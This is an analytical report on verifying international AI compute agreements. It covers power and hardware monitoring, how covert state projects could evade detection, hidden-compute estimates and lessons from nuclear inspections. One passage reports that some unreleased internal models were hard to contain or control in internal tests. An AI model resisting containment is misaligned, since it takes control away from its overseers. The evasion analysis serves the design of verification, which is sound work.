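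The test used one chip and one small model, and false alarms would be a problem at a larger scale. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted activity. At the same rate, a site with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. A single alarm is too little evidence to estimate the rate well, but even a rate a thousand times lower would mean 11 investigations an hour.

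In ordinary large-scale training, the chips compute together and then exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls with each cycle. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a meter that tracked this rhythm for the whole building. The best disguise they tried escaped detection for a full day in 13 per cent of simulated runs, and in small experiments it required 93 per cent more compute to train an equally good model. The study did not cover training without a regular rhythm. Some permitted work, such as processing large batches of documents, may have a similar rhythm and cause false alarms.

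Estimating the amount of hidden computing from power alone is much harder, because the energy needed for an operation varies. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this on A100 chips and calculated how much hidden work a perfect power meter could miss:

hidden work = (declared work × uncertainty in its energy cost + uncertainty in idle energy) ÷ lowest energy cost of hidden work

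In the worst case, the declared work takes up 42 per cent of the chip's capacity. Each declared operation may use between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), a difference of 1.09, and a hidden one may use as little as 0.51. The first part of the formula is then 0.42 × 1.09 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.90, and uncertainty about idle power adds 0.26. The total is 1.16 times the chip's capacity for declared work. It can exceed 1 because the hidden work may consist of simpler operations that the chip performs faster.

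If the verifier can also re-run the declared work and the operator accepts several other restrictions, the limit on unexplained computing falls to 5.9 per cent of capacity. That is a great improvement but may not be enough for a strict treaty. If the same share applied to 100,000 H100s, the unexplained computing could reach 10^24 operations in about two days.

### Hardware that rivals can trust

A device next to the chip could give more direct evidence than a power meter. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", discuss a small processor that would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with each AI chip. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), such a device could count the chip's operations, record which data went into a training run and prove that the chip had not done certain things. The same paper concludes that the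 technology still needs research and development.

The harder problem is persuading both sides to trust the device. Aarne and Petrie mention the suspicion that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, and expect similar doubts about any chip that one side designs alone. They suggest joint designs, or two processors, one from each bloc, that shut the device down if their results differ. Representatives of each bloc would stay at the factories, and testers would closely examine about one finished device in a thousand. If someone had sabotaged 1,000 devices, the testers would have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one.

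A flaw could seriously harm the operator. Compromising one device might be enough to steal a powerful model, and if the devices can withhold permission to run, a rival might find a way to switch off the chips. Cankaya considers it close to impossible to make chips that both sides trust, and cites a review from nuclear arms control that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". In Cankaya's design, each side trusts only its own computers, and both must inspect only simple parts, such as glass-fibre splitters and enclosures.

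That design still needs people on site. Guards and cameras would watch who enters, which equipment they touch and whether anyone moves a cable, and inspectors would remove randomly chosen parts to examine. The guards and inspectors would not need to see any code or data, but they would learn a good deal about the building and its staff. Cankaya suggests that the operator could make spying harder by insisting on teams with varied backgrounds whose members watch one another. No such team has yet worked in a rival's AI data centre.

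*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates proof of learning as needing more research. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends pilot programmes and attack tests before states rely on any of the technical checks.

### When training looks like inference

Many of these checks are meant to detect training, and they rely on it differing from inference. The difference was clearer when developers trained models mainly to predict existing text. Reinforcement learning, now an important part of training, itself involves inference, because the model has to generate attempts at a large number of problems. A program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful ones more likely.

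The share of a training run that is inference depends on what fraction of the model's attempts the developer trains on. Rahman and Tajdari note that training on a piece of text takes about three times as much energy as running the model on it. Suppose the developer generates ten words for every one it trains on, because many attempts are too poor or too easy to teach the model anything. For every 10 units of computing used to generate attempts, the developer then uses 3 to adjust the weights, so inference makes up 77 per cent of the run. If it trains on every word it generates, the share is 25 per cent.

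A treaty that limits training but not inference would therefore not cover most of the computing in the first case, unless it counted the attempts as training. Inspectors would then have to know what the attempts were for, which power use can't show. Sometimes the operator hasn't decided yet, since a company may answer a customer's question today and train a new model on the answer next month.

Committed records would be more useful than meters. Inspectors could use them to check whether text went to customers or to the chips that adjust the weights, and could return to them if a suspicion arose later. Cankaya likewise argues that totals, such as the FLOP used to train a model or the share of training at a site, are too coarse to expose covert development, and wants evidence that identifies each piece of work. But tracking where text goes would reveal more about the operator's customers and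 methods than a power reading does.

Inference weakens compute thresholds in another way. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, points out that a model trained with less compute than the threshold may match one above it if it can use much more compute for each answer. As a possible remedy, Ord suggests keeping a threshold of 10^26 FLOP for most models but setting a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models trained to benefit from long computation. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing rules that use compute thresholds and finds that all of them count training compute and none imposes any duty on inference.

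An agreement could instead limit all AI computing at a site, whatever its purpose. Inspectors could then check the limit mostly by counting chips and the hours they run. The limit would also constrain ordinary customers, since every question they asked would use up part of the allowance.

### Models that the public has not seen

Outsiders cannot tell from an owner's released models what its data centre is running, even in the owner's own country. Axios (2026) reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. These models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests, and many employees no longer believed the strongest could be safely released. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI said new safety requirements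 could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

Models that companies use only internally make it harder for a rival government to tell what a known data centre is doing. A government that follows public releases will underestimate how far the leading companies have got, and will do so by more if they release less. A model that works only on its developer's own research has no outside users who could describe what it can do, and from outside the data centre its work looks like additional inference.

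Embedded evaluators, who work inside an AI company but belong to another organisation, can see more. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, have access similar to employees'. Anthropic compares them to resident bank examiners. The company can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

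Such evaluators can notice things that no power meter would show, such as a strong unreleased model or a safety test that the company ignored. But unlike bank examiners, who usually have legal powers, they depend on agreements with the companies they examine. As with chip-location software, a rival government would have little reason to trust the other side's evaluators, particularly if the company can remove details from their reports.

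### Measuring ability instead of compute

If the purpose of an agreement is to limit what AI can do, inspectors could try to measure that directly. Perplexity, the measure OpenAI favours, was the suggestion of its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Evaluators give the model a text and record the probability p that it assigned to each token that actually came next. Then

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

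A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options each time. Better predictions lower perplexity, so a treaty would set a minimum that no model may go below. Unlike a compute threshold, this minimum would also apply to a model whose better algorithms let it reach that level with less compute.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's perplexity figures on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to work with others on the problem. But Kaplan objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that it is easy to game, and that a limit on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

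The last objection is particularly serious for verification, because a limit on perplexity would encourage the kind of training that inspectors find hardest to distinguish from inference. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Developers could also game the limit by making a model's predictions less confident, which worsens its perplexity score even if its first choice for every word stays the same. Companies divide text into tokens differently, so they would have to agree on a common text and unit before anyone could compare their figures.

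Perplexity could still be useful alongside other tests if someone other than the developer calculated it. Embedded evaluators could do so if they were allowed to choose the text and run the model themselves. They would also have to be sure that they had the company's strongest model and not a weaker version prepared for the test. Committed records could help, because the hash of the weights the evaluators tested should match the hash of the weights running in the data centre. A foreign government could have the calculation done in Cankaya's sealed room, where the verifier would learn the score without taking the weights away.

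### A trial at full scale

The largest servers in Rahman and Tajdari's experiments had eight chips, while some frontier data centres have more than 100,000. Nobody knows whether the checks would still work at that size, with real customers, frequent repairs and several kinds of training going on at once. One of Cankaya's open questions is whether attackers could run undeclared work on monitored hardware on a significant scale and get the results out. A trial in a working data centre could answer that question.

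The trial's organisers would install taps, meters and a sealed room at a large site and operate them for at least three months. One team of attackers would control the operator's software and try to run undeclared training jobs and remove the results. The inspectors would not know how many jobs there were or when they would start. A second team would control the verifier's equipment and try to steal weights and customer records planted for the purpose. Without this second team, the trial would test only whether the verifier can catch the operator, and the operator would still have no reason to let the equipment in.

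The hidden jobs should include reinforcement learning and work by cloud tenants. The trial would need at least 29 of them, for the same statistical reason as the blind search for concealed data centres. Suppose each used 1,000 H100s for up to 29 days, long enough to reach 10^24 FLOP. Together, the jobs would take up at most about 9 per cent of three months' computing at a site with 100,000 H100s. The organisers would also measure false alarms, how long the inspectors took to resolve them, how much secret data leaked, and how far the checks slowed normal work. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept a system only if it costs less than 10 per cent of the cost of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent.

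The two sides would have to agree on the passing scores beforehand, or each could interpret a mixed result in its own favour. They should also publish the equipment's designs, so that each government could build a copy and secretly try its best methods of attack on it before deciding whether to sign. Intelligence agencies are unlikely to reveal those methods in a joint trial.

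## What a hidden project could achieve

Taps, meters and sealed rooms can monitor only the chips that inspectors can reach. What a state could do with hidden chips depends on how many it has, how long it can run them and how far ahead everyone else is.

At 40 per cent of its rated speed, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The table shows what hidden stocks of different sizes could do at that rate if all the chips worked on a single training run.

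| Hidden H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP | Total in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months | 3.5 × 10^26 |
| 500,000 | 1.4 hours | 14 hours | 58 days | 1.7 × 10^27 |

### Proposed limits and existing models

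Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for AI agreements, four of which set numerical limits. The strictest, a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would set the limit at 10^25 FLOP, and *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* would set it at 10^27. A hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, about the size at which satellite detection starts to fail, would take three days to exceed the strictest limit and eight years to exceed the loosest.

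*A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* also limit how fast a group of chips may compute. The first sets a maximum of 10^19 operations a second, the rated speed of 10,000 H100s, and the second allows ten times as much. Speed limits give inspectors time, because a site within the lower limit would need at least about eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP. Both proposals would also require licences at a hundredth of these speeds. A secret site of 10,000 chips would be unlicensed, so it would break the rules from its first day, long before it reached the ceiling on training.

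The hidden site of 10,000 chips could repeat GPT-4's training in two months and DeepSeek-R1's in 12 days. GPT-4, from 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get*. With today's algorithms, the site would get a better model than GPT-4 from the same compute. Grok 4, released in July 2025, had the largest training run known to Epoch AI, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and repeating it would take the site four years.

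Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. On that trend, the largest training runs would now use about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, ten times as much as Grok 4's. But individual models can depart from the trend. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone* reports that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP to continue the pattern of earlier GPT models, but that OpenAI did not continue it. Josh You of Epoch AI believes OpenAI had found its large GPT-4.5 model worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. Compute is therefore only a rough guide to what a hidden project could build.

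### Why Plan A's covert project is slow

The most detailed public forecast of a covert project is *Covert AI Projects*, a supplement to *AI 2040*. It estimates that a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, starting a year before the agreement with the United States, could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, puts the median at roughly 0.5 per cent. The 1.5 per cent of chips that *Introducing Plan A* treats as hidden is therefore closer to a bad case than to the expected one.

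In the branch of the scenario where China cheats, its covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, half of them used for AI research, so the project has about one two-hundredth of the world's research compute. Its disadvantage against a single company is smaller. A member of the Plan A team, commenting on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, says that a covert project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal.

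That ratio is plausible. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, including the compute it used to serve customers. The same share of 200 million would be 20 to 30 million. If half of that went to research, OpenAI's research would have 20 to 30 times as much compute as the covert project.

A shortage of compute slows research because researchers have to train models to find out whether an idea works. Some ideas succeed in small models and fail in large ones, so the tests can be expensive. The AI Futures Project estimates that with ten times less compute, an intelligence explosion (the runaway process in which AI improves AI) would take about six times as long. Its 80 per cent confidence interval is 3.5 to 8 times. If each further tenfold cut has the same effect, a project with 30 times less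 compute would be slower by a factor of

6^(log₁₀ 30) ≈ 6^1.48 ≈ 14

A process that would take a leading company one year would then take the covert project about 14 years, or between 6 and 22 across the factor's confidence interval. This helps explain how *Introducing Plan A* can forecast that a covert project would need more than a decade, even though its rivals were close to superintelligence when the agreement began.

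The Plan A team also expects the project to have trouble getting help from legal AI. By the mid-2030s, companies in the scenario rent out AI as capable as the best human experts, but the agreement requires them to monitor how customers use it. A secret laboratory that repeatedly asked for help with AI research might be detected. The team estimates about a 10 per cent chance that a covert project's AI reaches the level of top experts undetected before 2040.

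*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives a risk of around 20 per cent that a covert project overtakes the agreement or gets close enough to force the other side to act. This estimate covers more outcomes than the 10 per cent figure, including projects that the other side detects but fails to stop. Both numbers are judgements based on a model that nobody can yet test against experience. The same co-author puts the chance that the agreement collapses or seriously degrades for other reasons at about 50 per cent in the first ten years.

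The AI Futures Project says its members had different intuitions about covert projects. It doesn't know whether governments will be able to tell early on that model weights are safe from theft, or how much a covert project could learn from other models' answers. Its uncertainty about the effect of scarce compute comes mostly from not knowing how fast software will progress.

### How long it takes to catch up

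As better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability, a small project can eventually match today's frontier models. If the amount needed falls by the same factor every year, then

years to reach today's frontier = log(compute gap) ÷ log(yearly factor)

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, a project with one two-hundredth of the frontier's compute could match today's frontier in log(200) ÷ log(3) ≈ 4.8 years. This estimate depends heavily on the rate of decline, which is uncertain.

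| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Project with 30 times less compute | Project with 200 times less compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 4.9 years | 7.6 years |
| 3-fold | 3.1 years | 4.8 years |
| 5-fold | 2.1 years | 3.3 years |
| 10-fold | 1.5 years | 2.3 years |

These are times to reach today's frontier, which will have advanced by then unless an agreement prevents it. They also assume that the covert project learns of every improvement and can use it. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates how much would leak under three policies. Under "total research transparency", companies publish their code and algorithms but protect the weights. Under "filtered transparency", selected auditors see the research and report on safety. Under "algorithmic security", the auditors work in isolation and can tell the outside world almost nothing.

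| Policy | Algorithmic progress that leaks | Model weights that leak | All progress usable by a covert project | Safety-relevant information that reaches the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 10% | 38% | 90% |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 1% | 24% | 40% |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | 0% |

Plan A calls for total research transparency, although this helps a covert project most. If 67 per cent of a threefold yearly improvement leaked, the project with 200 times less compute would need about seven years to reach today's frontier, instead of five if all of it leaked. (The original labels the 67, 47 and 14 per cent as progress "defended", but its totals are correct only if these shares leak.)

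Some improvements are hard to copy even after publication. Plan A's examples include huge collections of training tasks, software tuned to particular chips and methods that work only with large amounts of compute. The agreement therefore steers companies towards such improvements and larger training runs, and away from algorithms that a small project could use. If this worked, the compute needed for a given ability would fall more slowly than it does now, and a covert project would have to discover more for itself.

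A commenter on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* asked whether a covert project might leap ahead with an entirely different, brain-like design. A Plan A team member replied that sudden breakthroughs using much less than frontier compute seem to have been rare, and that people have long thought about such designs without success. That is a reason to consider such a leap unlikely, but a forecast based on steady trends can't account for it well. *Introducing Plan A* accepts that once academic hardware can train a dangerous model, agreements that don't rely on trust become impossible, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers.

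As algorithms improve, a hidden project can finish sooner by delaying its training run. Suppose a project with 10,000 H100-equivalents plans to train a model that would take 10^27 FLOP today. If it starts at once, training takes almost eight years. If it waits two years while the compute needed falls threefold a year, training takes about ten and a half months, and the model is ready in less than three years. The run would use only about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, well below a fixed ceiling of 10^27.

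The advantage of waiting is one reason to doubt that anyone would spend many years training a single model on a hidden cluster. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* treats one year as the practical limit for a training run. Frontier training runs have been lengthening by a factor of about 1.4 a year, and on current trends they could last a year by around 2029.

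### Shortcuts past the training run

A state that stole Grok 4's weights could skip the four years that 10,000 chips would need to repeat its training, and then train the model further. Scher and colleagues propose a stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP for such post-training, but the same chips would reach it in seven hours. Inspectors could hardly find the site in that time, so preventing the theft matters more.

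*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, warns that companies can't add adequate security at the last minute, because essential infrastructure takes years to deliver and nobody can redesign chips overnight. *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario by the AI Futures Project, predicted that spies would steal AI models and valuable algorithms.

Insiders can be hard to stop too. The Cipher Brief describes how Ding, a Google employee, stole secrets about the company's AI technology. By the time Google detected unauthorised uploads in December 2023, Ding had become the chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another, without telling Google about either. Ding did not steal a finished model, but knowledge of how to build and run AI computers would also help a covert project.

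Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, doesn't require a break-in. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* notes that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers reportedly distilled American models. The owner of the original model has already done the trial and error behind its answers. Monitoring customers and limiting what they can ask would make distillation harder. The AI Futures Project wants better ways to estimate how much ability distillation can transfer.

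A covert project can also start with a model that its developer has published. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier in cyber capabilities. An agreement could stop companies from publishing stronger models, but it couldn't recall copies people had already downloaded. Even a project with few chips would therefore start close to where the frontier was when publication stopped.

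DeepSeek's history shows how a modest organisation can collect the chips for such a project. Its parent, High-Flyer, was a finance company that wanted to model markets. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* says High-Flyer went from one GPU to 100 in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019, then spent roughly $180 million on two data centres. Only four other Chinese companies, all major technology firms, had as many chips. High-Flyer did not build in secret, and its purchases might have stood out in a good inventory, but an analyst who watched only AI developers would have missed it.

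If a model can do AI research, a hidden project with a stolen copy could use its chips to run many instances of the model as researchers. A model that uses a trillion weights for each token needs about two trillion operations to produce one. At a tenth of their rated speed, 10,000 H100s could then produce 500,000 tokens a second, enough for 10,000 instances writing 50 tokens a second each. These instances could work around the clock, but running them would leave fewer chips for their experiments. They would therefore solve a shortage of staff, but not the shortage of compute on which Plan A's forecast depends.

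### Training across several sites

A covert project may not need all its chips in one place. In distributed training, each site holds a copy of the model, trains it on different data and regularly exchanges updates with the others. The main obstacle is the size of the updates. For a model with a trillion weights, an uncompressed update is about two terabytes. Sending one every second would take a connection of 16 terabits a second, which is more than most buildings can get, but sending one every hour would take about 4.4 gigabits a second, which a good commercial fibre connection can carry. With infrequent updates, however, the copies drift apart between exchanges, so the project may need more compute to train an equally good model.

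Developers already split training runs between large clusters. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI did so for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It expects that developers who can no longer lengthen their training runs may spread them over more clusters instead.

Scattered small sites have achieved much less. The largest successful decentralised run was 0.1 per cent of frontier scale. If Grok 4 represents the frontier, that run used about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, half the ceiling in the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues. Under the treaty, a run of that size would already need approval, and one twice as large would be illegal.

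A government would have advantages over volunteers on the internet, since it could install identical equipment at every site and lease its own fibre. Ten sites with 1,000 H100-equivalents each would still perform 2.6 × 10^25 operations in 100 days if they lost a quarter of their efficiency, slightly more than was needed to train GPT-4. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a training run of that size across such small sites, so the loss could be much greater.

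Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across several sites than ordinary training. The sites that generate a model's attempts at a problem don't have to exchange updates with one another. They need a fresh copy of the weights from time to time, and they send back text, which is a small amount of data. Only the chips that adjust the weights have to be closely connected. If the inference used to generate attempts makes up 77 per cent of a run's compute, that share could be done away from those chips.

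A project spread across several sites would escape a rule that applies to each site separately. The speed limit in *A Narrow Path*, for example, would have to cover all the chips working on the same model, wherever they are. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly argue that undetected chips can break an agreement if their combined compute exceeds the threshold. They expect low-bandwidth training to make any given threshold harder to maintain.

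Splitting a project up also creates more opportunities to find it. If each of ten sites has a 10 per cent chance of being discovered in a year, and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one is discovered is 65 per cent (1 − 0.9^10). If one small site is discovered, the project might lose only a tenth of its chips, but investigators could use the site's records, staff and network connections to find the others.

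### When hidden compute matters most

A small hidden project would struggle to get near the frontier as long as everyone else keeps developing AI. Suppose the frontier's compute grows fivefold a year and better algorithms make each operation three times as productive each year, so that effective compute grows 15-fold a year. A project with 200 times less compute and the same algorithms stays about two years behind if its compute grows as quickly, and falls further behind if it doesn't. Open-weight models are only about half a year behind the frontier, at least in cyber capabilities, so the hidden project's models would be worse than those the state's rivals release for anyone to download.

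The covert project's share of the world's AI computing power would also shrink. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's total grew at that rate and the project got no new chips, its share would fall by a factor of about 16 in three years. This is one reason Plan A lets companies keep building data centres. But inspectors would need a far more accurate count to notice the same 500,000 H100-equivalents missing from a much larger total.

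A halt would give the same project time to catch up. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would stop dangerous advances but let people keep using current, safe AI. Suppose it froze the frontier at training runs of 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and the hidden project's own research reduced the compute it needed by a factor of 1.5 a year. With 100,000 H100-equivalents, the project could match the frontier with a 100-day run after six to seven years. With 10,000, it would take about 12 years. Once it caught up, it would have the most advanced AI in the world, despite having far fewer chips than the companies that had stopped.

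A covert project would also have to stay secret for several years. If the chance of exposure were 30 per cent each year, it would have less than a 10 per cent chance of staying hidden for seven years, though a small and loyal staff could improve those odds greatly. Two governments frightened enough of AI to stop their own companies might also be reluctant to build it in secret. But neither could be sure that the other was equally frightened, and a government that cheated successfully would gain more than it would if everyone were still competing.

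Hidden compute is therefore a greater danger to a long halt than to an agreement that lets open development continue. Continuing is not necessarily safer overall, because the open projects could themselves produce the dangerous AI that a halt is meant to prevent. Plan A combines the two approaches, with companies advancing until the mid-2030s and then pausing at the level of top human experts until about 2040. The pause gives a covert project several years to narrow the gap.

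How advanced AI is when the agreement takes effect may matter as much as the number of hidden chips. If AI cannot yet do most AI research, a covert project with stolen weights would still have to make the hardest advances with its own human researchers and little compute. If it already can, the stolen model may be able to do much of the research itself. The 6 to 22 years implied by Plan A's figures would then be a poor estimate, because the project would have much less left to do than a leading company's full year of work.

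## How states found hidden nuclear programmes and acted on what they knew

No government has publicly exposed a covert AI project, so forecasts of such projects rely on models. But secret nuclear programmes go back more than eighty years, and in that time governments have overlooked real programmes, feared ones that did not exist, and bombed sites without knowing what else the other side had.

### What counts as a failure

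Baker searched the public record up to about 2022 for serious violations of nuclear agreements that the monitors had missed. The strongest system of each type had no known major failure: IAEA safeguards backed by an Additional Protocol, the American and Russian inspections under the main missile treaties, and the CTBTO's sensor network. Earlier safeguards concentrated on declared plants, and Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities under them without the IAEA noticing.

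The old safeguards repeatedly missed secret plants, but they never failed if only a finished weapon counts as failure. Baker cites a count of seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while they belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. None acquired a weapon as a member, although North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

The strong systems have rarely been tested. Baker knows of no state that tried to build or run a secret plant for making nuclear material while an Additional Protocol applied to it. Iran is the only state known to have pursued weapons under a protocol, and inspectors found unexplained uranium particles at three undeclared sites there. Questions also stay open for a long time under the protocols. For 2021, the IAEA had not finished evaluating 60 of the 132 states with a protocol, so it could not yet conclude that those 60 had no undeclared activities.

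The CTBTO's detection of all six North Korean tests is better evidence. A network that detects only 60 per cent of such explosions would have about a 5 per cent chance of detecting all six (0.6^6). But North Korea announced its tests, so detecting them is little evidence of how well the network would detect a small explosion that a state tried to muffle.

A clean record also leaves out any secret programme that nobody has discovered. Baker gives two reasons to expect few of these. States that want nuclear weapons for deterrence or prestige usually want others to know about them, and new leaders often reveal what their predecessors hid. South Africa, for example, built six bombs, dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991, and disclosed them in 1993. The first reason is weaker for AI, since a government might gain more from a powerful system by using it secretly.

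Finally, Baker counted only missed violations. False alarms do not lower a system's score, although one of them helped to start a war.

### Iraq, Iran and Syria

Iraq secretly ran a large uranium enrichment programme for about nine years. It relied mainly on calutrons, huge electromagnetic machines that the United States had built during the Second World War and then abandoned as inefficient. Few Western analysts expected anyone to revive them. IAEA inspectors regularly visited the declared reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, while secret work went on in neighbouring buildings that they had no routine right to enter.

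The programme came to light only because Iraq lost the Gulf War of 1991 and had to admit inspectors with much wider powers. A defector described the calutrons, and inspectors then photographed lorries carrying them away. In September the inspectors seized documents about bomb design, and Iraqi forces held the inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days to try to get the documents back. American planners had started the air war with two nuclear sites on their target list, but inspectors eventually found more than twenty, according to the US Air Force's survey of the campaign.

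Further documents that emerged after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995 showed that Iraq had decided in August 1990 to take highly enriched uranium out of its safeguarded reactor fuel and make a bomb within months. The Gulf War interrupted the work. Baker finds that no state has attempted to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a safeguarded plant, and Iraq's plan may be the closest any state has come.

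The discovery of Iraq's hidden nuclear programme led to the Additional Protocol, and the IAEA also began to use powers it already had, such as environmental sampling. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, observe that detection has usually improved in bursts after a crisis. If the parties to an AI agreement also waited for a crisis before improving detection, they might learn just as much, but possibly too late to stop the project that caused it.

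Iran began secret work on centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, in about 1985. In August 2002 an Iranian exile group publicly identified a large site at Natanz, where Iran was building underground halls for tens of thousands of centrifuges. Western intelligence agencies may already have known about it. The rules that then applied to Iran required it to submit a new plant's design only about 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so building Natanz in secret was not clearly a breach. But Iran had also imported uranium and tested centrifuges without declaring it. *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) reports that the IAEA investigated Iran's covert activities until 2015 and began another major investigation in 2019.

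Iran put a second plant inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. American officials said they had watched the site for several years before becoming confident in 2009 that it was for enrichment. Iran informed the IAEA that September, apparently after learning that foreign governments had found the plant, and the American, French and British leaders made the plant public four days later. It had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, which was far too few to fuel a power reactor but enough to produce material for roughly one bomb a year. This made the civilian explanation hard to believe. New sanctions followed in 2010. An agreement in 2015 stopped enrichment at Fordow, but the United States withdrew from it in 2018 and Iran later resumed the work.

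Syria started building a reactor at Al Kibar, in its eastern desert, in about 2001, with North Korean help. The design was suited to making plutonium. Satellites could see the building, but Syria had given it extra walls and a false roof, so it did not look like a reactor. In early 2007 Israeli agents copied photographs of the building's interior from the computer of a senior Syrian nuclear official visiting Vienna. Israel bombed the building that September. Syria cleared the ruins and put up another building on the spot, but inspectors still found particles of processed uranium there in 2008. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that the building had "very likely" been an undeclared reactor.

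In these cases, people and documents did more than sensors to reveal what a site was for. A defector exposed the calutrons, exiles publicly named the Natanz site, and stolen photographs identified Al Kibar. Satellite images had shown Fordow and Al Kibar under construction, but not what they were for. Baker considers tips from national intelligence agencies irreplaceable for finding undeclared sites. These public accounts may understate the role of sensors, since governments keep their technical methods secret and some details come from unnamed officials.

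In North Korea, the first warning came from measurements. Inspectors checking the country's initial declaration in 1992 found that it had processed more plutonium than it admitted. But they were already inside the country, taking samples at a site North Korea had declared.

### Programmes that existed mainly in estimates

The United States started its atomic bomb project out of fear that Germany would build a bomb. Physicists who had fled Europe knew that Germans had discovered nuclear fission in 1938 and that Germany had excellent scientists. In 1942 the German army gave up on a bomb because it thought one could not affect the war, and the remaining work stayed small. The Allies learned this only in late 1944, when a mission following their troops captured German scientists' papers in Strasbourg. By then the Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people. Only one scientist, Joseph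 Rotblat, is known to have left because Germany had no bomb. The project carried on, and the United States dropped two bombs on Japan in August 1945. Better intelligence in 1942 might have changed the decision to race, but by 1944 the project no longer depended on a German threat.

The "missile gap" of the late 1950s arose because American analysts overestimated the number of Soviet missiles. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, they predicted that it would soon have hundreds of missiles able to reach the United States, and Khrushchev's boasts encouraged this belief. In June 1961 the CIA's director still estimated that there were 50 to 100 launchers. Better satellite photographs lowered the estimate to 10 to 25 by September, and the true number was probably about four.

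Satellites corrected the mistake within a year or so of their first success, an encouraging sign that large objects can be counted from space. Policy changed more slowly. John F. Kennedy had campaigned on the supposed missile gap in 1960, and as president he still expanded the American missile force far beyond the Soviet Union's. Many historians think Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for that American lead.

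In Iraq the error led to an invasion. In October 2002 most American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Much of the case concerned aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy, supposedly for centrifuges. Experts at the Department of Energy, who knew the most about centrifuges, correctly judged that the tubes were for artillery rockets. Documents that seemed to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger were forgeries. An Iraqi defector code-named "Curveball" had invented a story about mobile laboratories for biological weapons.

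The inspectors' findings were much more accurate. IAEA inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, and by early March they had carried out more than 200 inspections at 141 sites. The agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. Vice-President Dick Cheney replied that ElBaradei was wrong and that the agency had a history of underestimating Iraq. The invasion began days later. American search teams then established that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

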